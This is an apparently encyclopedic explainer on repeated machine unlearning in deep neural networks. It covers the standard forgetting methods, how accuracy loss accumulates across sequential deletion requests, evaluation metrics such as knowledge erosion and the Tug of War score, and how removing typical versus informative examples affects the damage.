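# Repeated unlearning in deep networks and its cumulative cost in accuracy

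## How a trained network is made to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters) arranged in layers. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error as a number called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. After many passes over the data, called epochs, every example has had some effect on the same set of weights. Deleting an example from the stored data afterward does not change those weights.

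Researchers have mostly tested unlearning procedures by running them once, on one group of deletions. But operators of real systems can expect deletion requests for as long as a model is in service. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that the performance lost each time a procedure is applied tends to accumulate.

### Why deletion requests arise

The best-known reason for making a network forget data is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to have their personal data erased. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) argues that erasing the stored record is not enough, because an attacker can still extract information from the trained network. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, typically by exploiting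 models' better performance on examples they were trained on. If the model predicts bankruptcy risk, membership alone may reveal something about a person's finances. In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs what a typical member of a class looks like.

Operators also delete data for their own reasons. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists out-of-date examples, outliers, wrong labels, data with harmful biases, and poisoned samples, which someone has planted to corrupt the model. The paper points out that the reason for deletion changes what counts as success. An operator removing a bias wants the model to get the deleted examples wrong as often as possible. For privacy, the error on those examples should be only as high as in a model never trained on them, since an unusually bad result on one person's record is a clue that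 someone deleted it.

The obvious way to make a network forget some of its training data is to train a new one without that data. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares this with faster methods for making an 18-layer network forget a random tenth of its training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Retraining took 43 minutes, while the faster methods took between eight seconds and a little over three minutes. Retraining takes about as long however little data is deleted, so a hundred separate requests to delete one image each would take about three days on the same equipment. Large models need tens or hundreds of processors for a single training run.

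Retraining takes time, and it also requires the original data, which the operator may not have. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) notes that privacy rules may forbid an operator to keep that data indefinitely for future retraining. A system that learns online, such as a chatbot, may never have stored a complete copy.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

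The forget set contains the training examples to remove in the current round. The retain set is the remaining training data, whose influence should stay. Researchers compare the model that an unlearning procedure produces with the retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Exact unlearning requires that the procedure produce the same probability distribution over models as retraining would. The definition concerns distributions because training is partly random: the starting weights and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement. In the version that Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, give, a procedure qualifies if, for any set S of possible models,

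P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that fix the tolerance. Setting both to zero brings back exact unlearning. Few of the methods in common use for deep networks come with a proof that they meet such a bound, and researchers mostly judge them by experiment.

Full retraining and sharding are both exact. In sharding, the operator splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only the models trained on the deleted example. The reduction in computation shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, changes to 150 data points are enough to affect all of them.

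Comparing a network's weights with those of the retrained reference is an unreliable test of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so a close match does not prove that a procedure removed anything. A large difference does not prove failure either, because retraining with slightly different settings would also have produced different weights.

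### One objective behind many methods

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, write most training-based methods as variants of a single objective, which the procedure adjusts the weights to make as small as possible:

J(θ) = λ × L(R, θ) − L(F, θ), with λ ≥ 0

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L(R, θ) is the average loss on the retain set and L(F, θ) the average loss on the forget set. Because of the minus sign, lowering J means raising the error on the forget set. The number λ sets how much weight the retain set gets in the bargain. One step of gradient descent on this objective is

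θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η × (λ∇L(R, θₜ₋₁) − ∇L(F, θₜ₋₁))

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The step size is η.

If the retain loss has a slope of 0.2 with respect to one weight, the forget loss has a slope of 0.5, and η = 0.1, then with λ = 1 the weight changes by −0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5), or +0.03. With λ = 3, it changes by −0.01, which lowers both losses, because the retain term now outweighs the forget term for this weight.

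With λ = 0 the retain set drops out and the step becomes θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + η∇L(F, θₜ₋₁), which is pure gradient ascent on the forget loss. The weight in the example now moves by +0.05. This raises the forget loss as intended, but it also raises the retain loss, because both depend on the same weight and the formula no longer has a term for the retain loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so the process has no natural end and the operator has to decide when to stop.

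The formula is an idealisation. Shi and colleagues apply it to relabelling methods, reasoning that, for small changes, these methods' updates point at least partly in the direction of gradient ascent on the forget loss. It does not cover methods that edit the weights without training steps.

### The standard methods

Gradient ascent, the case λ = 0, trains the network to increase its loss on the forget set. It was the fastest method in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, taking about eight seconds. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) gives the standard objection that the procedure does nothing to protect useful information about the retain set.

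Fine-tuning goes to the other extreme by leaving out the forget term and continuing to train on the retain set. It relies on what *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) and much of the literature call catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what further training no longer reinforces. Graves and colleagues object that this gives no guarantee of how long the forgetting will take, and Kurmanji and colleagues found that fine-tuning preserved accuracy but produced poor forgetting.

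NegGrad+ combines the two, descending on the retain loss while ascending on the forget loss. It directly optimizes the shared objective with λ above zero. The operator has to tune the balance between the terms, as *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) notes.

In random relabelling, the operator gives each example in the forget set a randomly chosen label, so a picture of a cat might be labelled as a truck, and then trains the network on the relabelled examples, usually together with the retain set. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) draws the label from all the incorrect ones, while *Forget or Fine-tune?* draws it from the full list, so an example occasionally keeps its true label. Because the method minimises a loss on the forget set, it does not push the loss up without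 limit, as gradient ascent can.

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, restricts which weights may change. Fan and colleagues compute the gradient of the forget loss at the original model and mark the weights where its absolute value exceeds a threshold. They found the median to be a good threshold, which marks about half of the weights. They then update only the marked weights, using random relabelling with an added retain term. *Forget or Fine-tune?* uses the name SalUn for a different procedure, which applies gradient ascent to the marked weights and trains the others on the retain set.

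SCRUB uses two copies of the network. The teacher is the original and stays frozen, while the student starts from the same weights and is trained. Training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's on the retain set and pushes them away on the forget set. The distance used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Kurmanji and colleagues add the ordinary loss on the retain set to the objective.

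BadTeach has a student and two teachers. On retain examples the student copies the original model, and on forget examples it copies an "incompetent" teacher, an untrained network with random weights. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) uses the whole forget set but only a small sample of the retain set. Unlike SCRUB, which drives the student away from its old predictions without specifying new ones, BadTeach gives the student specific predictions to copy on forget examples.

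Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no training steps. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) use the Fisher information, computed from squared gradients, to estimate how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole. If the ratio of the first importance to the second exceeds a chosen threshold, they shrink the weight, and a higher ratio means more shrinking. With the threshold at 10 and the setting for the strength of the shrinking at 1, a weight 20 times as important to the forget set as to the whole training data shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while one 5 times as important is unchanged.

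Amnesiac unlearning depends on records from the original training. Training proceeds in batches, small groups of examples that each produce one update to the weights. Graves and colleagues store those updates and, when a request comes, subtract every update from a batch that contained a deleted example:

θ′ = θ − (sum of the updates from the affected batches)

Subtracting a batch's saved update from the weights does not produce the same network as retraining without that batch. Suppose training used three batches in turn and the operator subtracts the second update. The third update is still in the weights, and the algorithm computed it from weights that the second update had already changed. Storage is also a problem. Li and colleagues needed 428 gigabytes of saved updates for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

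First- and second-order corrections estimate, in one calculation, the weights that retraining would have produced. Warnecke and colleagues start from influence functions, a statistical tool that describes how the best-fitting weights shift when some examples count for slightly more or less in the loss. According to the summary in *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the first-order version moves the weights along the difference between the gradients of the original data and those of the corrected data. When the operator deletes examples instead of correcting them, this reduces to one step of gradient ascent. The second-order version also uses the curvature of the loss, through an approximate inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Warnecke and colleagues prove guarantees for models whose loss has a single well-shaped minimum, such as logistic regression,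 but not for deep networks.

### Two meanings of "multi-round"

Multi-round unlearning can mean going over the same forget set several times to erase it thoroughly. SCRUB does this within a single request. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss oscillated when they optimized for forgetting and retention at the same time, so they alternate an epoch on the forget set with an epoch on the retain set, then finish with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any harm. The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference stay the same throughout. In a variant for privacy, they save the model after every epoch, then return to the version whose error on the forget set is closest to the final model's error on comparable examples that were never in the training data.

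Repeated unlearning can also mean handling a stream of new requests. A first forget set F₁ arrives and the procedure turns the original model θ₀ into θ₁; then F₂ arrives and θ₁ becomes θ₂. Grimes and colleagues call this iterative unlearning, and Shi and colleagues call it continual or sequential unlearning. The retrained model used as the reference changes with each request. With 50,000 training images and requests for 500 at a time, the reference is trained on 49,500 images after the first request and 45,000 after the tenth. The data from F₁ must also stay forgotten while the operator handles F₂ and later requests, a requirement that does not arise with repeated passes over one forget set.

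In a stream of deletions, the retain set has to leave out every example that anyone has asked to remove so far. The formal set-up in Shi and colleagues excludes only the current forget set. An operator who followed it literally would train on the first forget set, F₁, again while removing the second, F₂, which would undo the first deletion.

The two practices often occur together. For example, ten requests with five passes each require fifty passes over data to be forgotten, but the retrained reference changes only ten times.

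### Why each request starts from the last altered model

Grimes and colleagues explain that an operator who complies fully with a deletion request cannot keep θ₀ in storage. Its weights carry the influence of F₁, so honouring the first request means destroying θ₀ as well as the records. The operator therefore cannot avoid a long chain of alterations by returning to θ₀ when the second request comes and removing F₁ and F₂ together, which would keep the live model within one application of the original. Doing so would also require the examples in F₁, which the operator no longer has. The second request has to start from θ₁.

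The argument depends on why the data is being deleted. If a hospital removes scans because their labels are wrong, and no patient has asked for erasure, it may be free to keep the old model and scans and start from θ₀ every time. The hospital would still need to guard the old model. Grimes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker who can compare a model's outputs before and after unlearning may learn more about the deleted data than if nobody had deleted it.

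Starting from θ₁ changes what several of the methods do. SCRUB's teacher is supposed to model the retain set well, but in the second round the only available teacher is θ₁. If the first round damaged its predictions, the student copies the damage, although the ordinary retain loss works against this. The competent teacher in BadTeach has the same problem, and BadTeach lacks that loss term.

SSD has a different possible weakness. Foster and colleagues compute each weight's importance to the whole training set once, store the result and discard the data, so the stored values still reflect examples that have since been deleted. They hypothesize that this will be harmless over many requests because each request alters only a small fraction of the weights.

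Amnesiac unlearning is the exception, at least in theory. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that subtracting the updates for F₁ and then those for F₂ gives exactly the same weights as subtracting both sets at once. The order makes no difference because the method only subtracts stored updates and never computes a new gradient. But Graves and colleagues recommend a little fine-tuning whenever a deletion affects many batches, and the equality no longer holds if an operator fine-tunes between requests.

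In the other methods, each round computes its changes from the weights left by the previous round. Grimes and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found only one earlier unlearning paper that had measured test accuracy over successive rounds, and none that had done so on images.

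## How to measure accuracy loss over several rounds

Test accuracy is the usual measure of a classifier's utility, meaning how well it still does its intended task. Grimes and colleagues recommend reporting it after every round, but test accuracy alone does not show whether the deletions worked.

### What to record after each round

Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, measure accuracy on the retain set, the current forget set and, from the second round on, all the data removed in earlier rounds. In two of their datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) and a version of VGGFace2 (100 people to identify), each request deletes whole classes. For these datasets, they measure accuracy on test images of the remaining classes, the newly deleted classes and the previously deleted ones. Their third dataset, MUFAC, contains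 photographs of 1,216 people, which the model sorts into eight age groups. Each request deletes every photograph of 20 people, so no age group disappears. Here they measure accuracy on the deleted photographs themselves, the retain set and separate test data.

*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) runs four rounds of class removal and measures accuracy on earlier classes with both training and test images. Measuring both is useful because a model may still recognise images it trained on after it can no longer recognise new ones of the same class.

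Shi and colleagues test each forget set on the model from its own round and on every later model, which gives a grid of 210 entries for 20 rounds. The diagonal holds each model's accuracy on the forget set from its own round. Rising accuracy along the diagonal indicates weakening forgetting, in which later rounds remove their forget sets less well than the first did. Each row follows one forget set through the later models, and rising accuracy along a row indicates forgetting reversal, in which forgotten data becomes recognisable again. They also apply each method to one request in isolation, which helps to separate the effect of a request's late position in the sequence from the difficulty of its forget set.

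Average accuracy over the whole retain set can hide a loss on a small part of it. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore reports accuracy separately for the retained examples that most resemble the deleted ones.

A model can also misclassify a deleted picture and still treat it differently from a picture it never saw, so researchers add a membership inference test. Park and colleagues report the share of the forget set that an attacker judges was not in the training data. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports an attacker's accuracy at separating forgotten examples from unseen ones, where 50% is chance. It also reports the AUC, the probability that the attack rates a random forgotten example as more likely to have been in the training data than a random unseen one. According to the paper, chance-level results do not prove that unlearning succeeded. If an attacker can identify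 1% of the forgotten examples with certainty and can only guess about the rest, the people in that 1% have no privacy, but the AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

Grimes and colleagues found that most studies used a weak attack, a simple classifier given only the model's loss on each example, and that unlearning methods that resisted it did not necessarily resist a stronger one. But strong attacks require a lot of computation. One version needs 256 additional models and 10,000 unlearning runs on each, or more than 2.5 million runs for every method tested. For sequences of requests, Grimes and colleagues suggest a variant that needs only one unlearning run but estimates privacy less reliably.

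### Why each round needs its own reference

These measurements need a retrained reference for the same round, because their correct values depend on what the operator has deleted so far.

Losing training data lowers accuracy even when the unlearning is perfect. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, retrained a network after every request to delete 400 images from CIFAR-10. Average test accuracy was 91.44% over a sequence of 10 requests and 90.45% over one of 40. By the end of the longer sequence, almost a third of the training images were gone. Comparing an unlearned model with the original would wrongly attribute this loss to the unlearning procedure.

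Removing whole classes can raise the retrained reference's accuracy, because the model has fewer categories to confuse. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Park and colleagues, each round deletes three classes, and the retrained reference scores 76.60%, 76.71% and 77.20% on the classes that remain. The rise is small, about the size of the variation between runs, but an unlearned model that stayed at 76.60% would end slightly below the reference.

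The retrained reference model also sets the target accuracy on the forget set. On CIFAR-100 it gets none of the deleted classes right, because it never learned those labels. On MUFAC it puts 73.69% of the deleted photographs in the correct age group, because it learned about ages from photographs of other people. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* treats forget accuracy above the reference as insufficient forgetting and accuracy below it as over-forgetting. Over-forgetting is a form of over-unlearning, which means removing more than the forget set's own influence. Membership scores should also be compared with the retrained model's scores. In the test that Park and colleagues use, the retrained model scores 100% when whole classes are deleted but only about 60% on MUFAC, so a score of 100% on MUFAC would suggest over-forgetting.

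*Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies regression models and uses "deletion floor" for the error on the deleted target after exact retraining. If that error is low, a model can still predict the deleted record well after forgetting it.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, question the choice of reference. To certify closeness to the usual reference, a procedure has to account for everything deleted so far at every request, so the noise or computation it needs grows with the number of requests. For round r, they instead use the model that the same sequence of rounds would have produced if the current forget set had never been in the training data. This assumes that the other requests would have arrived anyway, which is false if, say,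 all the members of an organisation leave together.

The usual reference is better for measuring accumulated accuracy loss. The alternative has also been through all the earlier unlearning rounds, so it has lost much of the same accuracy, and a model that has degraded badly could still match it closely.

### Knowledge erosion

Knowledge erosion is the fall in accuracy on the retain set as rounds accumulate. Write Aₜ(S) for the accuracy, on a set S, of the model after round t, Rₜ for the retain set in that round, and T for the number of rounds. Park and colleagues define

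KE = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [Aₜ(Rₜ) − Aₜ₊₁(Rₜ₊₁)], summed from t = 1 to T − 1

Their CIFAR-100 results for SSD, the method that shrinks weights important to the forget set, illustrate how to calculate the average loss per round. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 68.49% after the first round, 53.80% after the second and 37.89% after the third. It fell by 14.69 points and then by 15.91, an average of 15.30 points a round.

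The middle value has no effect on that result. Written out, the sum is (68.49 − 53.80) + (53.80 − 37.89), and 53.80 cancels. The same happens for any number of rounds, so the formula reduces to

KE = [A₁(R₁) − A_T(R_T)] / (T − 1)

A model that drops sharply and partly recovers gets the same erosion score as one that declines steadily to the same end point. With fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76.73% to 68.48% and then rose to 71.95%, which gives an erosion of 2.39 points a round.

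The formula also leaves out any damage from the first round, because it starts from the model that round produced. On CIFAR-100, SSD was already 8.11 points below the retrained reference after that round.

The omission matters much more on MUFAC. SSD's retain accuracy was 64.29%, 64.23% and 64.19% over the three rounds, so its erosion is a nearly perfect (64.29 − 64.19) / 2 = 0.05 points a round. But retraining scored about 99.98%, so SSD had lost about 36 points, nearly all of them in the first round.

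According to the supplement to *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, the researchers tuned each method's settings only in the first round and then kept them fixed. This is realistic for an operator who cannot retune at every request, but the erosion they measured may partly reflect settings that no longer suited the altered model.

### Forgetting reversal and a probable misprint

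For forgetting reversal, Park and colleagues print this formula, where Fₜ is the forget set of round t:

FR = −1/(T − 1) × Σ [Aₜ(Fₜ) − Aₜ₊₁(Fₜ₊₁)]

The sentence before it describes a different comparison. There the second term is the accuracy on the forgotten data of round t + 1, which includes Fₜ, and not on the new forget set Fₜ₊₁. With Gₜ₊₁ for that forgotten data, the formula becomes

FR = −1/(T − 1) × Σ [Aₜ(Fₜ) − Aₜ₊₁(Gₜ₊₁)]

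The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, because it gives no reversal for SalUn on CIFAR-100, where the paper describes the reversal as "pronounced". Accuracy on each round's own forget set was 1.33%, 0.56% and 0.89%, while accuracy on previously forgotten data was 16.11% in the second round and 16.78% in the third. The printed formula gives −½ × [(1.33 − 0.56) + (0.56 − 0.89)] = −0.22 points, whereas the version in the text gives −½ × [(1.33 − 16.11) + (0.56 − 16.78)] = 15.50 points. The printed formula compares each round's accuracy on its own forget set with the next round's, so it measures how much forgetting weakens between rounds.

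From the third round on, the corrected formula still combines several earlier forget sets into one figure, which can hide differences between them. SalUn's 16.78% covers six classes, three from each earlier round. Accuracy on both groups might have returned to about 17%, or one might be at 34% and the other still at zero. The grid that Shi and colleagues use shows each group separately.

*Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images, and counts individual deleted images instead of averaging. An image counts as forgotten if the closest match recovered from the model has a similarity score below 0.7. The paper checks each image right after its deletion and again after the last deletion request. If 8 of 10 images pass the first check and 2 of those 8 fail the second, the reappearance rate is 25%.

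### The Tug of War score

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced a score that combines forgetting and utility by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference on several sets of data:

ToW = Π (1 − |a(S) − a*(S)|)

Here a(S) is the unlearned model's accuracy on the set S as a fraction, a*(S) is the reference's, and Π multiplies the terms for all the sets. The score is 1 if the two accuracies match perfectly on every set and 0 if there is a complete mismatch on any set. Zhao and colleagues use the forget set, the retain set and the test data. From the second round on, Park and colleagues also include the data forgotten in earlier rounds. Their published scores for their own method on MUFAC match this calculation when it uses accuracies averaged over their three runs.

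In the third round on MUFAC, SSD differed from the reference by 35.79 points on the retain set, 8.56 on the forget set, 22.47 on the test data and 2.61 on the forgotten data. Its score is

0.6421 × 0.9144 × 0.7753 × 0.9739 = 0.443

The table gives the same calculation for every round, from the averages that Park and colleagues report.

| Dataset and round | SSD, retain accuracy (%) | Retrained reference (%) | Gap (points) | Tug of War |
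|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, round 1 | 68.49 | 76.60 | 8.11 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100, round 2 | 53.80 | 76.71 | 22.91 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-100, round 3 | 37.89 | 77.20 | 39.31 | 0.560 |
| MUFAC, round 1 | 64.29 | 99.97 | 35.68 | 0.458 |
| MUFAC, round 2 | 64.23 | 99.98 | 35.75 | 0.439 |
| MUFAC, round 3 | 64.19 | 99.98 | 35.79 | 0.443 |

Unlike the erosion score, Tug of War detects the damage on MUFAC in the first round. But it doesn't show what went wrong, because ten points of lost utility lower the score as much as ten points of incomplete forgetting. A model that does better than the reference on test data is also penalized as much as one that does worse by the same amount. Including the forgotten data in the second round adds a term to the product, which can lower the score even if no other gap has widened.

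### What averages hide

The MUFAC figures for SSD are averages of three runs, each with different people to delete, and the results varied widely. In the first round, retain accuracy had a mean of 64.29% and a standard deviation of 42.49 points. With three runs and a ceiling of 100%, those numbers are possible only if one run collapsed to between 4% and 5% and the other two stayed at 88% or higher.

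The forget set shows the same pattern. SSD's mean accuracy there was 65.69%, only 8 points below the reference's 73.69%, which suggests fairly successful forgetting. But the standard deviation of 40.87 points implies that two runs had forgotten very little and still classified roughly 90% or more of the deleted photographs correctly, while the third got only about 8% right. If the two more accurate runs were about equal, each would have a first-round Tug of War score of around 0.74, and the third would score below 0.01. The published averages give a score of 0.458, which is far from the score of any of the three runs.

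Averaging over rounds causes a different problem, because it hides how accuracy changes from one round to the next. Shen and colleagues summarise their main experiment by averaging each measure over 20 rounds. One method they compare, Unroll, has a mean test accuracy of 86.97% on CIFAR-10, against 91.19% for retraining. The gap of 4.22 points could be a constant loss that appeared in the first round. It could equally be the result of a steady decline of 0.4 points a round, which would put the model 8 points behind after 20 requests and, if it continued, 16 behind after 40. An operator deciding whether to keep using the method needs to know which of these happened, but the average is the same in both cases.

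Shen and colleagues also define a running total, called regret, which adds up each round's gap from its reference, measured by a loss that covers both retention and forgetting. If regret is plotted against the number of rounds, a constant gap produces a straight line and a widening gap produces an upward curve. The final total alone, like the average, doesn't show whether the gap stayed constant or widened.

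### Low accuracy on forgotten data in a collapsed model

By the third round on VGGFace2, SSD recognised none of the people deleted in any round, as did the retrained reference, and its forgetting reversal was zero. But it also recognised only 1.98% of the test images of the 91 people in the retain set, compared with 96.67% for the retrained reference. The model had stopped working, so its failure on the deleted faces is not evidence of selective removal. Its Tug of War score was low, at 0.053, almost entirely because of the retain term.

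A membership test is not conclusive either, because a network that does badly on everything gives the simpler attacks little difference between members and non-members to exploit. Shi and colleagues guard against this in their definitions, which count weakening forgetting and forgetting reversal only while utility stays stable.

Forgetting scores do not always improve when a model collapses. *AMUN* (2025), which fine-tunes a model on the forget set and slightly altered copies of its images, found that without access to the retain set, accuracy on retained and test data fell as requests accumulated. Its measure of unlearning also worsened, which the paper attributes to the weakening of the model itself.

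## Removing typical data and removing informative data

On MUFAC, SSD collapsed in one of three runs, although all three used the same settings and deleted the same number of people. Results like this suggest that the damage depends heavily on which examples the operator removes. In *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the same procedures to remove two kinds of forget set. One held typical data, which are ordinary training images that resemble many others. The other held informative data, which here were synthetic images that summarise the training data.

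### The same procedures on two forget sets

Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). They tested gradient ascent, the first- and second-order corrections, and amnesiac unlearning, and did not let any method repair the model with retain data. They tuned each method on typical data to unlearn as thoroughly as possible without noticeably lowering accuracy, then used the same settings and number of epochs on the informative data.

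Each CIFAR-10 forget set had 100 images, ten per class, which is 0.2% of the training data. The original model's test accuracy was 89.52%, and one application of each method gave these results:

| Method | Test accuracy after removing typical data (%) | After removing informative data (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 89.39 | 69.79 | 19.60 |
| First-order correction | 89.30 | 67.36 | 21.94 |
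| Second-order correction | 89.58 | 57.51 | 32.07 |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 86.01 | 10.25 | 75.76 |

With ten classes, 10.25% is about what a model would get by guessing. In all sixteen combinations of method and dataset, removing informative data left test accuracy at least 19.6 points lower than removing typical data did.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a separate comparison of network architectures, also with 0.2% informative data on CIFAR-10, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 31 to 41 points, and by at least 31 points with ResNet-18.

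Ma and colleagues also ran multiple rounds of unlearning on the same forget set. Accuracy usually fell by less than 10% when the set contained typical data, but it fell by more than 40% when the data was informative. The reference model, retrained without the forget set, is the same however many rounds are run, so repetition cannot justify a further fall in accuracy.

### Why accuracy fell

Ma and colleagues argue that the loss is inevitable because a model learns a great deal from informative images, and forgetting them removes that knowledge. As evidence, they trained networks on very small sets of images. With one CIFAR-10 image per class, a simple convolutional network reached 28.2% accuracy when trained on informative images and 13.0% when trained on typical ones.

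This experiment measures how much a network learns from an image on its own, which can be very different from how much the image adds to 50,000 others. Ma and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 without the informative images, to check that including them had done no harm. That model is the retrained reference for this deletion. It scored 89.72% on CIFAR-10, against 89.52% for the model trained with them, and the two models differed by at most 0.37 points on the other three datasets. The network had already learned almost everything in the summaries from the ordinary photographs.

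Exact deletion would therefore have reduced accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10, the four methods ended between 20 and 79 points below the reference because their updates over-unlearned. The updates damaged knowledge that was still available in the retain set, and the methods had no way to restore it.

Another part of Ma and colleagues' explanation fits the evidence better. They describe the informative images as close to the centres of their classes, and suggest that gradient ascent on them changes weights that matter more to the model. To raise the loss on a typical cat image, the procedure has to weaken features that the model also uses to classify thousands of retained cat images. With λ = 0 in the shared objective, nothing in the update preserves accuracy on those retained images. Amnesiac unlearning damages the model differently, by subtracting updates that later training had built on.

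The experiment does not rule out that real examples behave differently from synthetic summaries, that a few steps on the retain set would repair most of the damage, or that settings tuned for each request would prevent it. The study's main measures also leave out accuracy on the forget set, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of data were forgotten equally well.

### Real images with a high privacy risk

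Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence*, provide some evidence on the first two points. They picked 100 real CIFAR-10 images on which a strong membership inference attack succeeded especially often, and compared them with 100 images chosen at random. They tuned each method for each dataset and network. The original ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.59% on validation data, a held-out set much like test data. L1-sparse, in the last row of the table, is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

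| Method | Validation accuracy, random images removed (%) | Validation accuracy, high-risk images removed (%) | Forget accuracy, random (%) | Forget accuracy, high-risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 95.35 | 95.25 | 95 | 78 |
| Gradient ascent | 94.38 | 86.86 | 100 | 80 |
| Random relabelling | 93.79 | 93.91 | 96 | 80 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.14 | 90.69 | 94 | 78 |
| BadTeach | 94.11 | 93.55 | 96 | 85 |
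| L1-sparse | 89.94 | 90.05 | 95 | 74 |

Accuracy fell by 7.7 points when gradient ascent removed the high-risk images and by 0.2 when it removed the random ones. Retraining without the high-risk images gave 95.25%, slightly more than the original model, so the 7.7-point loss is again due to over-unlearning. Real images can therefore cause over-unlearning too, though the loss was much smaller than with the synthetic summaries.

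The other approximate methods all train on retained images as well, and for them the choice of forget set made a difference of at most 0.6 points. Retain data seems to have removed the extra accuracy loss from deleting high-risk images, but not the loss from the methods themselves, since fine-tuning ended more than four points below retraining in both cases. Neither study tested retain data on synthetic summaries.

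The comparison for gradient ascent is also less even than it looks, because the procedure hardly changed the model and so could do little damage to it. Afterward, the model still classified all 100 random images correctly, while the retrained reference classified 95 correctly.

The reason is probably the loss function. If the model gives probability p to the correct class, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's raw score is p − 1, so an image that the model classifies correctly with near certainty produces almost no gradient. Chen and colleagues report confidence for images vulnerable to model inversion, which they found also tend to have a high membership risk. In one CIFAR-10 class, the average confidence was 0.9920 for these images and 0.9992 for random ones. The corresponding slopes are −0.0080 and −0.0008, so the gradient on that score is initially about ten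 times as large for the vulnerable images.

### Memorised, atypical and informative examples

Chen and colleagues call their high-risk images "informative" because the model's predictions on them are less certain, as measured by higher entropy. They describe such images as usually atypical, ambiguous or from underrepresented groups. Ma and colleagues use the same word for images close to the centre of a class. These are nearly opposite kinds of example, so results about one kind may not apply to the other.

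Memorisation has a more exact definition, which Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For training example i, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a dataset D,

mem(i) = P(model trained on D predicts yᵢ for xᵢ) − P(model trained on D without i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 98% of models classify a picture correctly when it is in the training data and 8% do when it is not, its memorisation score is 0.90. A clear photograph of a common kind of car might be classified correctly by 99% of models in both cases, giving it a score of zero.

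Atypical examples tend to have high scores because the model can learn little about them from the rest of the data. A mislabelled picture is an extreme case, since a model can only learn the wrong label by memorising it. According to Feldman's theory, some memorisation is necessary for good accuracy when the data includes many rare kinds of example, because a rare training picture may be the only one that helps the model classify a similar test picture.

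Ma and colleagues did not measure memorisation scores for their summaries, but the scores are probably low, since a network trained on thousands of ordinary cat pictures should recognise a picture that summarises cats. Removing that picture by gradient ascent can still be very destructive, because a low score means only that exact deletion would hardly change the prediction on that picture, not that an approximate update will do little harm to other predictions.

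### What memorisation does to unlearning

Zhao and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by memorisation score and formed three forget sets of 3,000 images: those with the lowest scores, those closest to 0.5 and those with the highest. They tuned every method separately on each set for the best Tug of War score. This removes one weakness of the comparison in Ma and colleagues, but an operator could not tune this way, because calculating the score requires the retrained reference.

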